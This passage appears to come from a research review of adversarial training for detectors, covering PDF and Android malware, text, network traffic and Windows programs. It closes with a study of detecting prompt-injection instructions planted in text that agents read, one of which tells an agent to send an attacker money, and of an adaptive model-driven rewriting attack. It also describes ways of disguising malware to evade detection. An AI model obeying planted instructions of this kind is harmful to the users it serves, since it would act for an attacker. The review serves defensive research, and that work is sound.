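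Adding a single piece of code changes many features at once. Counting changed features, a common way to measure an attacker's effort since Lowd and Meek, therefore made Sec-SVM look much more secure than it was. However, Sec-SVM was not trained on attacks, so this experiment does not show whether training on feature-space attacks would have helped.

### Four PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues tested whether feature-space attacks can stand in for real ones on PDF malware in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017, final version 2019). They ran Li and colleagues' retraining procedure once with feature-space attacks and once with EvadeML, a program that alters actual PDF files. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, then runs the result on an isolated system to check that it is still malicious.

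Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a PDF by its structure, which is a tree of objects. Each feature records whether a particular path exists in the tree. SL2013 has 6,087 features, and Hidost has 961 because it merges paths with similar meanings. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines with curved decision boundaries.

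The feature-space attacker minimises

s(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where the second term is the manipulation cost and λ is usually 0.005. It uses the same kind of local search, with random restarts, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files each detector still caught after EvadeML had tried to disguise them.

| Detector | No attack training | Trained on feature-space attacks | Trained on EvadeML |
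|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | not needed |

For the structure-based detectors, feature-space training produced more than half the improvement that training on EvadeML did, but about a third of the files still evaded detection. Tong and colleagues consider this inadequate. The comparison is demanding, because the detectors in the last column were trained against the same program that later attacked them. But it shows that SL2013 and Hidost could have done much better with the features they had.

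Feature-space training worked completely for the content-based detectors. The version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features didn't need it, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that EvadeML can easily change how many objects of some kind a file contains, but a feature that records only whether there are any will often stay the same.

Feature-space training also made all four detectors catch less unaltered malware at very low false positive rates, which malware scanners need to maintain.

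### Features the attacker has to keep

The feature-space attacker in these experiments could delete any feature, including those that come from the malicious code itself. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They searched for them in three steps:

1. Delete each object from a malicious file in turn and run what is left. If the file is still malicious, the deleted object's feature is not conserved.
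2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from an innocent file and run the result. If the file is still malicious, that feature is not conserved either.
3. Combine the lists from different files. Discard a feature, along with any that depend on it, if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in.

This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Many of these features concern JavaScript, which often carries the malicious code, but others concern parts that nearly every PDF has, such as pages. The method doesn't extend to numerical features, for which it is less clear what counts as breaking the function.

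Ordinary feature selection does not reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to 8 features, only 3 of them were conserved. To include all 8 conserved features, the model had to keep 510 features. Feature selection picks out features that differ between malicious and innocent files, but a feature can be essential to an attack and still be common in innocent files. Conversely, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, but an attacker can easily add one.

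The change to the attack model is small. The attacker still minimises the score plus the manipulation cost, but now

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i

Retraining against this attacker raised the number of files caught from 62 to 87 for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 for Hidost. It also restored most of the accuracy on unaltered files that the classifiers had lost through feature-space training.

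Training against a more restricted attacker can make a detector harder to evade. Suppose no sales pitch works without the word "offer". An unrestricted attacker deletes it anyway, so the training data fills up with spam that lacks the word, and the filter learns not to rely on it. If the attacker has to keep "offer", the word appears in every disguised message and remains useful evidence. Something similar probably happened with the PDF detectors.

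Conserved features are not enough by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features caught all of EvadeML's files, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a 4% false positive rate. A detector that flagged every PDF containing JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

The choice of conserved features also matters. When the researchers held only the JavaScript features fixed, as an expert might, SL2013 caught all 100 files, but Hidost caught only 53, compared with 70 after training with no features fixed. Fixing the wrong features can therefore be worse than fixing none.

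### Attacks the detectors had not trained on

Detectors trained on EvadeML, a real attack, did much worse when Tong and colleagues tested them against five other attacks. The earlier results had supported training on a real attack where possible, but most of these detectors caught nothing when tested against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to decide which features to add. Detectors trained on feature-space attacks with conserved features caught everything in the MalGAN test.

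That is the most striking contrast in the paper, but MalGAN, which produces feature vectors rather than files, is also the least realistic of the five attacks. Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF. Still, the attack takes place in feature space, so it is not surprising that feature-space training protects against it.

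The other attacks used actual files. A strengthened version of Mimicry, which makes a malicious file resemble chosen innocent ones, got most files past the numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML, but few past the version trained in feature space. Another attack exploited a bug in the software that computes PDFRate's features. The numerical detector caught about 30% of these files after training on EvadeML and 100% after feature-space training. A detector that used only conserved features caught none, because the bug hid those features. But the yes-or-no PDFRate caught 98% after feature-space training with the conserved features held fixed, so it had learned to use other evidence too.

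Reverse Mimicry, which puts malicious code into innocent files, was harder to stop. The attack can place JavaScript on paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't use as features, so the JavaScript can't affect their output, whatever weights they use. Feature-space training with conserved features still helped Hidost, which caught nearly 20 percentage points more files than a version that used only the conserved features. Tong and colleagues suggest that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

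EvadeML finds disguises that work against a particular detector, and a detector trained on them can learn to recognise those disguises without becoming robust in general. Mądry and colleagues' network had the same weakness after training on one-step attacks. A feature-space attacker can change a sample's features in many more ways, so training against it prepares a detector for a wider range of disguises, as long as the attacker keeps the features that real malware needs.

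### Text, network traffic and Windows programs

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked the same question in three domains. Unrealistic attacks are appealing because they are much faster to generate. Producing one altered Windows program that still worked took 45 seconds, while altering its feature vector took 0.002 seconds. At that rate, the 1,500 altered programs they used for training would take about 19 hours to produce one after another, compared with 3 seconds for 1,500 vectors.

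The table gives the percentage of realistically altered inputs that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Task | No attack training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| news topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
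| botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic attacks worked perfectly for botnet traffic, helped a little with text, and did almost nothing for malware. Generating up to four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference for text or malware.

Only the malware result compares feature-space attacks with attacks on real objects. Both text attacks change actual sentences. The realistic one swaps words for synonyms, and the unrealistic one swaps characters, which produces misspellings that a proofreading program mostly catches. For botnet traffic, both attacks change feature vectors, but the realistic one also keeps related features consistent, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. Its designers say the resulting vectors always correspond to possible traffic, but nobody generated that traffic in this experiment.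 The Rbot detector was also poor even without an attack, with an area under the ROC curve of only 63.5%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the attacks move an input. For botnet traffic, the average cosine similarity between the realistic and unrealistic changes was between 0.88 and 0.97, so the changes went in nearly the same direction. Both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For text, the similarity was about 0.9, but the misspelled sentences clustered in a few places while the ones with synonyms were more spread out. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39.

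The attacks also differed in how far they moved inputs. The researchers divided the distance each attack moved an input by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. For malware, this ratio averaged 42 for the realistic attack and about 0.02 for the feature-space ones. (The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for the average of 42 and 629 for one of the averages of 0.02. These must be swapped, so a few extreme files probably account for much of the 42.) The realistic attack therefore moved files far outside the region that the feature-space attacks explored, and in that situation Pierazzi and colleagues' first result offers no protection.

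Making the vectors satisfy more rules did not solve this. One of the feature-space attacks on malware satisfied all of the researchers' rules, such as that the number of imported functions a file lists can't exceed its total number of imports. Training on this attack lowered detection slightly, to 75.8%. The attack mostly changed how often each byte value occurred, probably because those features were the easiest to change within the rules. The real attack also changed hundreds of features that describe imported functions. FraudBench and TabularBench use such rules to make their attacks more realistic, but a vector can satisfy every known rule and still be unlike anything a real attacker would produce.

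Some of the failure on malware may also be due to how the researchers trained the detector, a random forest. Because a random forest has no gradient, they computed one of the feature-space attacks on a neural network and added the results to the forest's training data. Tong and colleagues attacked the detector itself and retrained it over several rounds, which gives feature-space training a better chance of working.

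### Android apps in disguise

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, followed Tong and colleagues' design closely, with the same local search and λ, 40 malicious apps for retraining and 100 for testing. They also tried a much cruder feature-space attack that flips features at random until the detector makes a mistake. The table gives the percentage of disguised apps caught by Drebin and by a neural network with the same features. In each row, the last column is for a detector trained on the disguise it was tested on.

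| Detector | What the disguise hides | No attack training | Local search | Random flips | Same disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | suspicious calls and addresses | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin | text in the code | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin | all permission requests | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Drebin | some permission requests | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| network | suspicious calls and addresses | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
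| network | text in the code | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| network | all permission requests | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| network | some permission requests | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |

Training on the local search made the detector worse in four of the eight cases, and training on random flips worked better in five. The weak points the search found in the detector evidently had little to do with how these disguises worked. Berger and colleagues conclude that feature-space attacks are a poor substitute for real ones, and report a gap of up to 96% across their wider experiments.

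The results are worst for disguises that hide permission requests, which Drebin weights heavily. An app needs its permissions, so a builder might well treat them as conserved features. The disguised app still has them, but the feature extraction software fails to detect them. The bug in PDFRate caused the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is to fix the feature extraction, since retraining can only produce a classifier that works without the missing information.

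Each disguise also follows a fixed recipe that doesn't use the detector's weights or outputs, so a detector that has seen 40 examples can learn to recognise it. EvadeML kept searching until it found an evasion that worked, so 96% against it is a much stronger result than 88% against a fixed disguise. Berger and colleagues did find that training on one disguise sometimes protected against others, whereas training on EvadeML didn't protect Tong and colleagues' detectors against other attacks.

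### Searching only among edits that work

If real attacks are too slow to train on and feature-space attacks are too unlike them, a defender can combine the two by searching only the feature changes that correspond to known real edits. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that an attacker who knows this correspondence can limit the search in the same way.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, take thousands of code fragments from benign Android apps (3,143 for Drebin's features) and record in advance which features each fragment adds. The attack then searches for a combination of fragments that evades the detector. The search is fast because it takes place in feature space, but every step corresponds to code that someone could add to a real app.

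A program learns by trial and error which fragments to add, with a reward whenever the detector's malware score falls. In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against the current detector, collected all the evasions it found while learning, and added them to the detector's training data. Afterwards, fewer than 17% of attacks succeeded, whether they came from a newly trained attacker or from the simpler method that Pierazzi and colleagues used. A detector trained only against the simpler method was more than five times as vulnerable to the learned attacker.

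Both detectors had trained on realizable attacks made from the same fragments, so the attacks had to be varied and strong as well as realizable. McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of their examples, which arises because an attacker that is still learning tries many different combinations for each app.

The protection weakened when the attacker had fragments that the defender had not used in training. Updating the detector with recent malware, as any provider would have to do, restored detection of new malware but also weakened the protection, unless the researchers attacked the recent malware too and added the results to the training data.

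The approach depends on the recorded effects being accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that the same code can have different side effects in different apps, so a finished app's features may not exactly match the prediction. They put the code into each app and checked the resulting file, whereas McFadden and colleagues calculated most of their success rates from the recorded effects.

### Instructions hidden in text

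Language models turn text into embeddings, long lists of numbers such as the BERT vectors in Benfield and colleagues' phishing example. Developers can therefore train a text classifier against small changes to the embedding, which are quick to compute, although the altered embedding may not match any actual text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that earlier researchers did this mainly to make classifiers more accurate on new text. It remained unclear whether such training also protects against deliberate rewording.

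Liu and colleagues studied agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. An attacker can plant an instruction, for example to send the attacker money, in a web page or message that the agent will read. Their detector deletes any sentence it classifies as malicious before the agent processes the text. A small neural network classifies each sentence using two embeddings of 1,024 numbers. One represents the sentence alone, and the other is the difference the sentence makes to the embedding of the whole text together with the user's request.

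They trained the detector in two ways. In the first, an attacker could change each number in a malicious sentence's embedding by up to a quarter of the average size of such numbers. In the second, a language model with no information about the detector paraphrased the malicious instructions in seven styles. A parameter α set the weight of the attacked examples in training.

Another language model tested the detectors by rewriting each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt to improve the next. For two collections of tasks, the table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack and the percentage of these adaptive attacks that succeeded. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and more complex than those in the other collection. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, but two other models gave similar results.

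| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| detector without attack training | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| trained on embeddings, α = 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| trained on paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| trained on embeddings, α = 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
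| trained on paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Training on feature-space attacks gave nearly the same trade-off as training on paraphrases, which did slightly better, so feature-space attacks were almost as useful here as real text. But the detector provided most of the protection before any attack training. On AgentDyn, reducing successful attacks from 8.6% to 2.9% left the agent able to complete only 7% of its ordinary tasks, because the detector deleted so much harmless text.

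A builder could also make the detector stricter without attack training, by lowering its threshold. On AgentDyn, halving the threshold reduced successful attacks to 6.9%, the same as training on embeddings with α = 0.01, but the agent completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks instead of 24.7%. Attack training therefore did more than make the detector stricter. On AgentDojo, halving the threshold reduced successful attacks to 7.3% without lowering the number of completed tasks, so a small amount of attack training had no clear advantage.

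Feature-space training may work better on text embeddings than on the features of a PDF or an app. Rewording a sentence changes many of the numbers in its embedding slightly, and so does a feature-space attack. Adding code to an app turns on a particular group of yes-or-no features and leaves the rest unchanged, a pattern that a general search is unlikely to reproduce. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, training on misspellings prepared classifiers poorly for synonym attacks even though both attacks produced real text, perhaps because the misspelled sentences covered so little of the space around the originals.

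Liu and colleagues suggest that certified defences might therefore work for text too. But a certificate would protect only against rewordings whose embeddings lie within the certified distance, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until its embedding falls outside that distance.

The result also concerns a small classifier whose embeddings come from a separate, fixed model. Training a language model against changes to its own internal layers is a different problem, because the training also alters how the model represents text.
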